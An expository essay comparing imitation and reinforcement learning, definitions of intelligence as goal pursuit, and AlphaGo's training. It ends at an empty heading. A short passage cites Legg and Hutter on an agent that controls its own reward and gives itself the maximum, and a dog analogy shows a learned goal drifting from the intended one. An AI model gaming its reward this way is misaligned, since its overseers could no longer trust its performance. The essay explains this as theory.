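# Goal-directed AI systems and supervised learners: what it means for a system to set and pursue its own goals

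## Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and four senses of "goal"

An AI system is goal-directed if we can explain its behaviour well by saying that it aims at some outcome. Many definitions of intelligence centre on setting and pursuing goals, and people who hold such a definition often use it to sort AI systems into two groups. In their view, systems that learn to reproduce what humans did or wrote merely imitate, while systems that learn by trying things out and keeping what succeeds pursue goals. They put AlphaGo, the Go program with which the London company DeepMind beat one of the world's best players in 2016, in the second group.

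Whether that sorting is correct depends on what the two kinds of training do to a machine and on what "goal" means. The word has at least four senses in this area, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

### Models, losses and imitation

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a board position, and produces an output, often a list of probabilities over possible answers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters in many small steps to raise or lower some measured quantity. If the quantity measures error, researchers call it a loss, and training lowers it.

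When the outputs are actions, the model is a policy, which is a rule, usually probabilistic, for picking an action in each situation. The term is used for robots and game players, and *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) also applies it to a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The situation is then the text so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

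In supervised learning, every training example comes with the correct answer. *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (Manning, 2020) gives the example of a computer that learns to name dog breeds from pictures labeled by people. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. The loss is 0 when that probability is 100%, about 0.36 at 70%, and about 4.6 at 1%, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

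In self-supervised learning, the correct answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to write labels by hand. *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, describes training on text as removing a word from a passage, having the model guess it, and adjusting the model if the guess is wrong. Manning classifies next-word prediction as unsupervised learning because it needs no labels. However, the model is adjusted in the same way as in supervised learning, with the missing word in place of the label. In that sense, a next-word predictor is a supervised learner whose correct answer is whatever word a human writer put next.

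People can continue the same text in different ways. Given enough examples with the same beginning and different continuations, the model learns the distribution of the continuations, as Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Models*. If half of the people who typed "good" went on to type "morning" and a third typed "evening", the loss is lowest when the model assigns those words probabilities of a half and a third.

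### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, without being given correct answers. From time to time it receives a reward, a number that scores what happened after an action. Unlike a label, which identifies the right action, a reward scores only the action the learner took, so the learner has to try other actions to find out whether they score higher.

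In her book chapter *Rewards for Robots*, Melanie Mitchell explains reinforcement learning with a robot dog named Rosie that has to learn to kick a ball. Rosie's state is the number of steps between it and the ball. It can step forward, step backward or kick, and it receives a reward of 10 only when its foot hits the ball. At first it acts at random. In Mitchell's example, it first kicks the ball by luck on the 351st attempt, and the learning algorithm writes a 10 in a table beside "kick, at zero steps". In the next round, Rosie happens to step forward from one step away and reaches a position that already has a high value in the table. The algorithm writes an 8 beside "forward, at one step", a lower value because the reward is further off. Over more rounds, the algorithm adds values for positions farther from the ball. In Mitchell's simulation, with starting distances of up to 25 steps,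 Rosie needed about 300 rounds to do the task perfectly from any starting position.

The numbers in the table are values. The value of an action in a state is a prediction of how much reward the learner will eventually collect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. A value function gives this prediction for every state, or for every action in every state. A step towards the ball earns Rosie no immediate reward, but it has a high value because it can lead to reward later. In a game whose only reward comes at the end, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the value of a position is the predicted chance of winning from it. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead.

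Mitchell adds a caution about describing a program as "wanting" reward. The 10 is a number in memory, and Rosie has "no intrinsic desire for treats, positive numbers, or anything else". An algorithm that people wrote uses the number to change the table. This is hard to dispute for Rosie, since anyone can read the table and see all there is.

### The two update rules

Rosie's table stores values. Other reinforcement learners adjust the policy directly, and with these the comparison with imitation is closest. One training step for an imitator looks like this:

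$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^{*}\mid s)$$

And one step for a reinforcement learner:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the quantity after it fastest, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. In the first rule, $a^{*}$ is the action the human took. In the second, $a$ is an action the learner drew from its own policy, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $b$ is a baseline, typically the average reward in that situation.

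The imitator always makes the human's action more likely. The reinforcement learner makes its own action more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below, in proportion to the gap. The gap is an estimate of the advantage, which *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes as how much better an action is than the average action in the same state. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action reduces the noise in the updates, often by a lot, without changing their average direction.

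The logarithm in the second rule lets the learner estimate the gradient of its expected reward from sampled actions. The learner should climb this gradient, which is the sum over all actions of $R(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)$, but computing the sum requires knowing the reward of every action. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, recall that multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi(a)$ gets around this. Since $\nabla\pi/\pi$ equals $\nabla\log\pi$, the sum becomes the average of $R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$ over actions drawn from the policy, which the learner can estimate by acting and recording the results. The algorithm, REINFORCE, goes back to a 1992 paper by Williams. It needs the rewards but no formula for how actions lead to them.

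The two update rules differ only in the source of the action and the multiplier in front. Davis and Recht remark that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning on outputs that the model generated. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) makes the reverse comparison, treating imitation as a policy update on a teacher's samples with the advantage fixed at 1. Small differences in an update rule can still lead to quite different behaviour.

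### Two moves

Suppose a game comes down to one choice. Human players choose move A 70% of the time and move B 30%. A wins 40% of games and B wins 60%, so the humans mostly play the worse move.

Take the imitator first, and let $p$ be the probability that it gives to A. Averaged over the human games, training raises $0.7\log p + 0.3\log(1-p)$. The slope of that expression is $0.7/p - 0.3/(1-p)$, which reaches zero at $p = 0.7$. A perfect imitator therefore plays A in 70% of its games and wins 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46% of them, exactly as many as the humans do. The win rates of the two moves never entered into its training. (If its makers had it play its likeliest move every time, it would always play A and win only 40%.)

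A learner rewarded with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss has an expected reward of $0.4p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.2p$, which rises as $p$ falls. The learner therefore settles on B and wins 60% of the time. This time, the training never used the human preference for A.

At the human starting point, the average reward is 0.46, which we can use as the baseline for the second rule. Move A earns 0.40 on average, 0.06 below the baseline, and move B earns 0.60, 0.14 above it. A lucky win with A scores 0.54 above the baseline and temporarily makes A more likely, but over many games A's below-baseline average makes its probability drift down.

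This depends on the learner playing B at least occasionally, because a policy that never plays B gets no information about what B earns. Davis and Recht make the same point about language models, arguing that no refinement of the method can make progress if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer. Imitation is one way to get a good enough starting policy. The gap of 14 percentage points also depends on the humans making mistakes. If they had always played B, the imitator would win 60% too, and nobody could tell from the results which kind of training had produced which player.

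Supervised learning can also be turned into reinforcement learning. Of every 100 human games, A produces 28 wins and B produces 18. An imitator that trains only on those 46 wins plays A about 61% of the time and wins nearly 48% of its games, slightly more than the human players' 46%. If it then plays its own games, trains on the wins and repeats the process, each round multiplies the odds of A against B by two thirds. After ten rounds it plays A about 4% of the time and wins more than 59% of its games. Each round is ordinary supervised learning, but selecting the wins shifts play toward B. Davis and Recht analyse a close relative of this procedure, rejection sampling, as reinforcement learning because it raises (approximately) the logarithm of the probability of success.

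### Four things that "goal" can mean

The training objective is the quantity that the training procedure raises or lowers by adjusting the system. For a spam filter, it might be the average loss on messages that users have marked as spam or genuine. The filter need not represent that quantity. After training, the engineers could delete the loss formula and the filter would sort mail exactly as before.

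A given goal is an outcome that people specify for a system through a reward, a win condition or an instruction. For example, a nurse gives a delivery robot a goal by telling it to take a box of medicine to the third floor, and the robot chooses the route. Manning uses a hospital delivery robot to explain that AI researchers call a system "autonomous" when it plans its own steps towards a specified goal without micro-management. He notes that the word does not mean self-governing, which is its sense in politics and biology.

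A learned goal is the outcome that a trained system's behaviour actually aims at, which may differ from the one the trainer intended. For example, an owner who wants her dog to come indoors might give it a biscuit whenever it comes in from the garden at her call. The dog may instead start going out every few minutes so that it is outside when she calls.

A self-set goal is one that the system itself chose or generated, by whatever standard. For example, a child alone in a yard decides on her own to bounce a ball on a racket fifty times without dropping it. Her goal is self-set even if she picked up her taste for records from an older brother, because the definition depends only on who chose the goal, not on where the standard came from. Whether a goal belongs to a system in some fuller sense is a separate, disputed question.

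Some of these senses already differ in the game with two moves. The imitator's makers may well want it to win, and may even tell it to, but its training objective is the probability of human moves. The reinforcement learner's training objective is expected reward, which closely matches its given goal of winning. Its learned goal is harder to identify, because a policy that always plays B does the same thing in this position whether its behaviour aims at winning or just at playing B. To tell which, one would have to stop the training, change the rules so that B loses, and see what it plays.

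### Why an objective cannot be the dividing line

The update rules show that both the reinforcement learner and the imitator have an objective. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) explicitly treats imitation as maximising an objective, the loss function with its sign reversed. People supply the imitator's objective by choosing the examples and the loss function, and the reinforcement learner's by deciding that a win counts 1 and a defeat 0. Neither update rule includes a step in which the learner chooses its objective.

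Having a reward does not distinguish supervised learners from reinforcement learners either. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite the imitator's update as a reinforcement learner's. The learner samples its own answers, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the expert's exactly and 0 otherwise. Each reward is then weighted by one divided by the answer's probability. This weight makes up for how rarely an unpractised learner would produce the expert's answer by itself, so the two updates are equal on average. Wu and colleagues offer the rewriting only as a theoretical interpretation, but they also used it to modify training. They suspected that the weight does damage because it becomes enormous for answers to which the model assigns low probability, so they cancelled it. Across five mathematics tests, a small language model gained an average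 of 15.66 points from the corrected version, compared with 2.09 from ordinary imitation.

It is therefore not a mathematical error to say that an imitator "seeks reward", but the number it maximises measures something different from a reinforcement learner's. *NFT* (2025) describes supervised learning as fitting the distribution of the data and reinforcement learning as maximising a reward fixed in advance. In the two-move game, the imitator's number depends on what people played, while the reinforcement learner's depends on who won.

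## Defining intelligence by the pursuit of goals

If intelligence is defined as setting goals and pursuing them, an intelligent system must choose its own goals and be able to achieve them. A hospital robot that finds its own way to the floor a nurse has named pursues a goal but does not set it. The best-known definitions in AI research require only the ability to achieve goals.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, wrote in 1998 that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes the muscles, tools, money and luck that achieving goals also takes. A surgeon who breaks her wrist can achieve less, but she is no less intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes a fuller version, in which McCarthy adds that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees. His definition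 applies regardless of who chose the goals.

In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two more of the founders of AI, described an intelligent system as one that can behave in ways "appropriate to the ends of the system" and adapt to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity (quoted in Wang, *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*). They don't ask how the system came by its ends, so these need not be goals it set for itself. A chess program, for example, aims for checkmate because its programmers gave it that end.

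The AI researchers Legg and Hutter condensed ten experts' definitions of human intelligence into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". None of the ten definitions requires choosing goals. The psychologist Robert Sternberg comes closest, defining intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your life, but he takes it for granted that people want things and doesn't count the wanting as part of the skill.

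*Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, a 2000 white paper from the US standards institute NIST, comes closer to saying that an intelligent system must set its own goals, but it doesn't make this a requirement. It lists ten features of an intelligent agent, including a goal, which it defines as "the overall assignment to the system". An eleventh, "Feature X", is labelled unknown, and what belongs there depends on who creates the system's topmost goal and whether the system can formulate a goal internally. The contributors suggest that autonomy needs feedback loops inside the system as well as through the world.

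The white paper also helps to show why the word "set" needs care. In a layered control system, an action chosen at a coarse level becomes the goal of the finer level beneath it. The robot's order to deliver medicine becomes "get to the lift", which becomes "turn left in the corridor". Such a system constantly sets goals, as does anything else that plans in stages. If subgoals count, saying that a system sets its own goals adds almost nothing to saying that it pursues goals. The claim is worth debating only for ultimate goals, which serve no further goal.

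### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition into a formula. An agent, $\pi$, is a policy that can draw on everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward, possibly at random. The agent's score in one environment, $V_\mu^\pi$, is the total reward it can expect there, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum over the set $E$ of all such environments that a computer could simulate:

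$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$K(\mu)$, the complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The environments must be weighted unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and equal weights would give no finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that people taking IQ tests are expected to apply the same principle. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next.

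Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits with weight 1/8 and a complex one of 5 bits with weight 1/32. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one gets 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. A second agent that scores 0.5 and 0.9 gets 0.5/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.091. The second agent earns more total reward (1.4 against 1.0) but ranks lower because most of its reward comes from the environment with less weight. If there were two 5-bit environments with these same scores, the agents would tie, and with three the second agent would rank higher.

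The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. If another language described the simple environment in 5 bits and the complex one in 3, the scores would be about 0.041 and 0.128, and the order would flip. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem. They expected the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they knew of no elegant way to single out the right one.

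The formula gives sensible results on easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess has a tiny weight and the machine can do nothing else. A simple table-based learner, much like Rosie the robot dog, scores higher because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run, gets the highest score. It considers every possible environment and every possible future.

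Most of the technical objections concern the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them this way. No program can compute $K$ exactly for every environment, so Legg and Veness (2011) warn in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward. A real test could only sample environments and approximate their complexity.

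### The goal comes with the environment

The formula does not require the agent to choose a goal. Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. Suppose the player is instead paid a dollar for each wrong guess. The best guess is then zero or two, either of which is wrong three times in four. An agent that switches its guess is following a change of goal that somebody else made. An agent that decided for itself to keep trying to guess correctly would get a lower score.

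Legg and Hutter say that the environment implicitly defines the goal. They chose this arrangement because building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining a goal in words would require an agent that understands language, which rules out dogs and cats. A reward signal avoids both problems. In a narrow sense, every agent then has the same fixed goal of collecting reward, but in a broader sense the goal is flexible because an environment can reward anything.

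They also consider putting the reward inside the agent. They note that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents, and that humans interpret events internally, as when a hot object causes pain. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs, and the measure would become meaningless. They suggest that a more accurate model would have three parts, the agent, the environment, and a separate goal system that monitors the environment and rewards the agent.

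A measure of how well an agent achieves goals is hard to extend to how well it sets them, because an agent that is free to choose its ultimate goals can choose one it has already achieved. Scoring agents on how well they set goals would therefore require a standard for which goals are worth choosing, which a measure of achievement doesn't include.

### Which goals can a reward express?

The measure represents every goal as a reward, so it covers all goals only if rewards can express them all. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who denies that language models have goals, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this hypothesis and McCarthy's definition together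 imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

In a related proposal, "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. This is a claim about abilities, whereas the reward hypothesis is about what goals are. The reward hypothesis could be true even if this claim were false, because a learner that never tries the right action may learn nothing from a reward that expresses the goal perfectly.

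*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the truth of the reward hypothesis depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Bowling and colleagues make that precise. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did, and of gambles between histories. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

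- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one.

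A ranking that satisfies all four has a utility function $u$, and it is then easy to construct a reward: after each step, pay the agent the change in utility. The catch is that working out the payment may require remembering the entire past. Reinforcement learners usually get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which amounts to

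$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Here $t\cdot A$ means taking step $t$ and then continuing with $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. An opening step can shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if it obeys all five axioms.

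In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed that no Markov reward captures certain tasks, including some ordinary ones, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. In one of their examples, the agent has to act differently in two situations, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which. Suppose a robot passes two doors and should open exactly one. If it opened the first door, it must get more reward for leaving the second shut than for opening it. If it left the first door shut, it must get more reward for opening the second. A reward that doesn't depend on what happened at the first door can't meet both conditions, but one that also takes into account whether the robot opened that door can.

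Memory doesn't help with every case. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit attached can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest average fares, provided that late arrivals average no more than one a day. Plan A brings in 200 dollars a day with one late arrival, and plan B brings in 300 with two. The firm prefers A, since B breaks the limit. If the cars stay in the garage every other day, A averages 100 dollars and half a late arrival a day, while B averages 150 dollars and one late arrival. Both plans now meet the limit, so the firm prefers B. Expected reward can't produce this reversal, because if A has a higher expected reward than B, then alternating A with idle days also has a higher expected reward than alternating B with idle days.

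Completeness can fail too. A judge may be unable to rank justice against mercy and yet not be indifferent between them, since a slight gain in one would not settle the choice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a single reward can't represent such incomparable goals, and recommends staying open to other languages for describing goals. Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a solution for special cases, and prefer a single reward because they consider it more general. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies directly to them and disputes this preference.

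These results limit the formula more than the informal definition behind it. The taxi firm clearly has a goal, and one dispatcher can be better than another at achieving it, even though no single reward captures what the firm wants. The results also don't support the setting claim, because Bowling and colleagues apply the same axioms whether the agent holds the preferences or a designer holds them and sends the agent rewards.

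### An intelligent servant

A secretary can run a minister's office superbly without having any opinion on what the government should do. She spots the missed connection in next week's travel plans, knows which letters need an answer today, and gets two feuding departments to share a budget. She would serve the next minister just as well. She has plenty of intelligence if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. A definition that required choosing the ultimate goals would imply that her work shows none, which seems wrong.

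Her private life complicates the case because she presumably chose her career and her friends, and we may give her credit for that. Suppose instead that a servant wants only to carry out instructions. It would still be just as good at getting things done, and we would much more naturally say that it lacked autonomy than that it lacked intelligence.

A defender of the setting claim can reply that real instructions are vague. A servant told to "run the house well" has to decide what "well" means, and one who waters the garden on schedule even when it is raining is not intelligent. This is partly right, because there is no sharp line between interpreting a vague order and choosing a goal. But a good servant interprets the order by asking what the employer would want, and so chooses the goal only in the limited sense of choosing by someone else's standard.

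Wang judges definitions by four requirements that he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The claim that an intelligent system must choose its own goals does poorly on similarity, because people would ordinarily call a servant intelligent even if someone else set the servant's goals. It also does poorly on exactness until someone defines "choosing". It is most likely to do well on fruitfulness, because it gives researchers a reason to build systems that look for things to do instead of waiting for tasks. That may be a good research programme even if the claim is a bad definition of "intelligence".

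### A forecaster that wants nothing

One hard case for defining intelligence by the pursuit of goals is a hypothetical forecaster, human or machine, that wants nothing, not even to be right, but gives excellent probabilities for tomorrow's weather, a jury's verdict or the next word of a letter.

Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective. They set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That may be true of a mind that never produces anything, but anyone can read and use the forecaster's predictions.

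Another way to apply their measure is to place the forecaster in environments that reward correct predictions. It would score well there, with the tester supplying the goal. It would do badly wherever the reward depends on acting, unless something turned its forecasts into choices. A short program could do this by having the forecaster predict the result of each available action, then taking the action with the best predicted result. This works only if the forecaster can predict the results of actions that nobody has taken yet, and if there aren't too many options to check. Where it does work, the forecaster supplies most of what McCarthy called the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, even though it has no goals itself.

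This question already had a practical version in 2007, as Matt Mahoney had proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in typed conversation, with a test of how well a program compresses text. Good compression and good prediction are mathematically equivalent, and the score, in bits per character, is the same kind of negative logarithm as the loss of a next-word predictor. The best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people needed about 1. Legg and Hutter accepted that an extremely good compressor of dialogue could pass the Turing test, but they were less sure that it would easily become a general-purpose AI. In criticising another test, they remarked that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

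How intelligent the forecaster is depends on whether intelligence means having the ability to pursue goals or using it. McCarthy's wording suggests having the ability, and people keep their abilities while they sleep. On that reading, the forecaster has a good deal of intelligence, or at least the largest ingredient of it. It has none by the stricter standard of the psychologist James Drever, who wrote in 1952 that intelligence is present where an individual is aware, however dimly, that its behaviour is relevant to an objective.

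### Adapting with too little, learning with less

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that the system has limited processing power, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and need timely answers, and that some of them may be tasks it doesn't already know how to do. A paramedic at a road accident works under these conditions. She has only two hands, the patient is getting worse, and her training may not have covered the injury.

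Wang objects mainly that AIXI, the ideal agent in the Legg–Hutter definition, has infinite computing power. He points out that intelligence tests have time limits, and that people don't usually regard checking every possibility and picking the best as an intelligent way to solve a problem. Legg and Hutter had already considered definitions with resource limits, including an earlier one of Wang's, and called the addition of such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, there is no need to mention them, and if they aren't, it would be odd to deny intelligence to an unbelievably powerful machine because it had no such limits. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

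The rat example is a good reply to anyone who equates intelligence with efficiency, but Wang makes a different point. He thinks a system needs to adapt only because it is short of knowledge and resources. With unlimited resources and a procedure that always works, it would just be computing. AIXI therefore isn't intelligent at all by Wang's definition, although Legg and Hutter give it the highest possible score.

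Wang also objects that in Legg and Hutter's framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This isn't quite right as stated, because what the environment does next may depend on everything the agent has done. Only the rule by which the environment responds is fixed. Both sides agree that intelligence is not the same as success. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who offers you twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time, and hands each over if you answer "yes", but will shoot you if you say "yes" to the thirteenth. By then "yes" is the intelligent answer, even though it is fatal. Legg and Hutter deal with such accidents by averaging over many environments, while Wang judges each adjustment against the system's past experience, whatever happens afterwards.

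In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew to begin with, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. He objects to measuring skill alone because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training. Suppose two learners both come to win 60% of their games in the two-move game, one after twenty games and the other after twenty thousand. Chollet would rate the faster learner as more intelligent, other things being equal.

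The Legg–Hutter measure partly accounts for how quickly a system learns. It adds up reward from the first step, so a slow learner's early mistakes lower its score. But it doesn't lower the score for built-in knowledge, and Legg and Hutter don't think it should. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a table succeeded across a huge range of environments, they would not care how it did so. By Chollet's definition, a table that held all the answers from the start would have no intelligence, because it would have acquired no skill.

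Neither alternative requires a system to choose its ultimate goals. Wang's system must be open to whatever tasks arise, including tasks people give it, so the servant can qualify. Chollet needs a way to score each task before he can say that anyone has become skilled at it, and the task's designers provide the scoring.

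## AlphaGo: from copying human moves to playing to win

The 2016 version of AlphaGo began as a supervised learner and still relied on imitation when it played matches, although AlphaGo is the standard example of a machine that learned to achieve a goal instead of copying people. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games, so the two kinds of training can be compared fairly directly.

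In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible move sequences in Go and 10^123 in chess, too many for any computer to check.

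A program can shorten its search by looking only some number of moves ahead and then estimating who is winning, and by ignoring unpromising moves. For chess, programmers wrote good estimating rules by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, notes that nobody found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn from data.

### Predicting human moves

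DeepMind first trained a policy network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. It trained the network on 28.4 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, each paired with the move a strong amateur had played there. Training used the imitator's update rule from the first section, which makes the human's move more likely regardless of who won the game. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

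The best version of this network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time on positions that the researchers had held back from training. The best earlier result by another group was 44.4%. The 57.0% version averaged its predictions over eight rotated and reflected copies of the board and took about 55 milliseconds per position, so in matches DeepMind used a faster version that scored 55.4% and took about 5 milliseconds. The more accurate version won 69% of games against the faster one when neither looked ahead, but only 5% when both played as part of AlphaGo's search, where speed matters.

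The researchers also trained a much cruder imitator, called the rollout policy, from small patterns of stones. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves but took just 2 microseconds to pick one, so AlphaGo could use it to play games out to the end quickly.

### Improving by self-play

Next, the researchers copied the policy network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning. It played against opponents drawn at random from a pool of its earlier versions, so that it wouldn't just learn to exploit the latest one. It received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. The researchers updated its weights with REINFORCE, the reward-weighted rule from the first section. This stage took one day and about 1.3 million games.

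The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network it started from. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulated games for each move. Silver and colleagues describe this stage as adjusting the policy towards "the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy".

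The two networks had the same structure, and the second started with the first one's parameters, so the 80% figure is good evidence that rewarding wins improved the play. Imitation also helped, since three weeks of it had produced a decent player before training with rewards began.

### Estimating who will win

The third stage produced a value network, which predicts the winner from a position. The researchers first trained it on complete human games. This worked poorly because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the results of particular games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

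The AlphaGo team fixed this memorisation by generating more than 30 million games of self-play and taking a single position from each. The human collection, with about 160,000 games, could not have supplied so many independent results. In every self-play game, the imitating network played the opening, the program made one move at random, and the reinforcement-trained network then played both sides to the end. The network trained on these positions had an error of 0.226 on them and 0.234 on new ones, so it was no longer memorising.

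### Combining the parts in a search

During a match, AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through thousands of simulations. For each move $a$ in each position $s$ of the tree, the program stores three numbers. $P(s,a)$ is the probability from the policy network, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions they reached. Each simulation works its way down the tree by repeatedly taking the move with the highest

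$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The bonus $u$ is large for moves to which the policy network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries them. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it with the value network and also plays the game to its end with the rollout policy. It averages the two results and updates $Q$ and $N$ for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has visited most often.

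Take the two-move game from the first section, in which people choose A 70% of the time although A wins 40% of games and B wins 60%. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, A is worth −0.2 and B is worth 0.2. Suppose each evaluation returns exactly these values and the bonus equals $P/(1+N)$. With both averages starting at 0, the search tries A first, since its score is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. A's score then falls to −0.2 + 0.7/2 = 0.15, so the search tries B, whose score becomes 0.2 + 0.3/2 = 0.35. B's score never drops below 0.2 after that. After ten simulations, the search has visited A once and B nine times, and the program plays B. (In the real formula, the bonus also grows with the total number of simulations, which brings the search back to neglected moves now and then.)

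In AlphaGo, $P$ came from the policy network trained to imitate human moves, not the self-play network. The self-play network was the stronger player on its own, but the search worked better with the imitator. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The self-play network helped indirectly, by generating the games used to train the value network.

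During games, AlphaGo used two components that imitated human moves and a value network trained on the results of self-play. The researchers measured each part's contribution by removing or replacing it and rating the resulting program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The full program on a single machine was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without rollouts. It fell furthest, to 2,077, when a cruder policy replaced the imitating network.

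The version without the value network learned only from human moves, with no reinforcement learning. Its policy network had a rating of only 1,517 when it simply played its most likely move. Adding a search that played games out and counted the wins raised this by about 900 points, to well above the best commercial Go program in the test. This version aimed at winning because the engineers had built a search that picks moves by how often they lead to wins.

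The full program won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016, a similar system with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

### AlphaGo Zero

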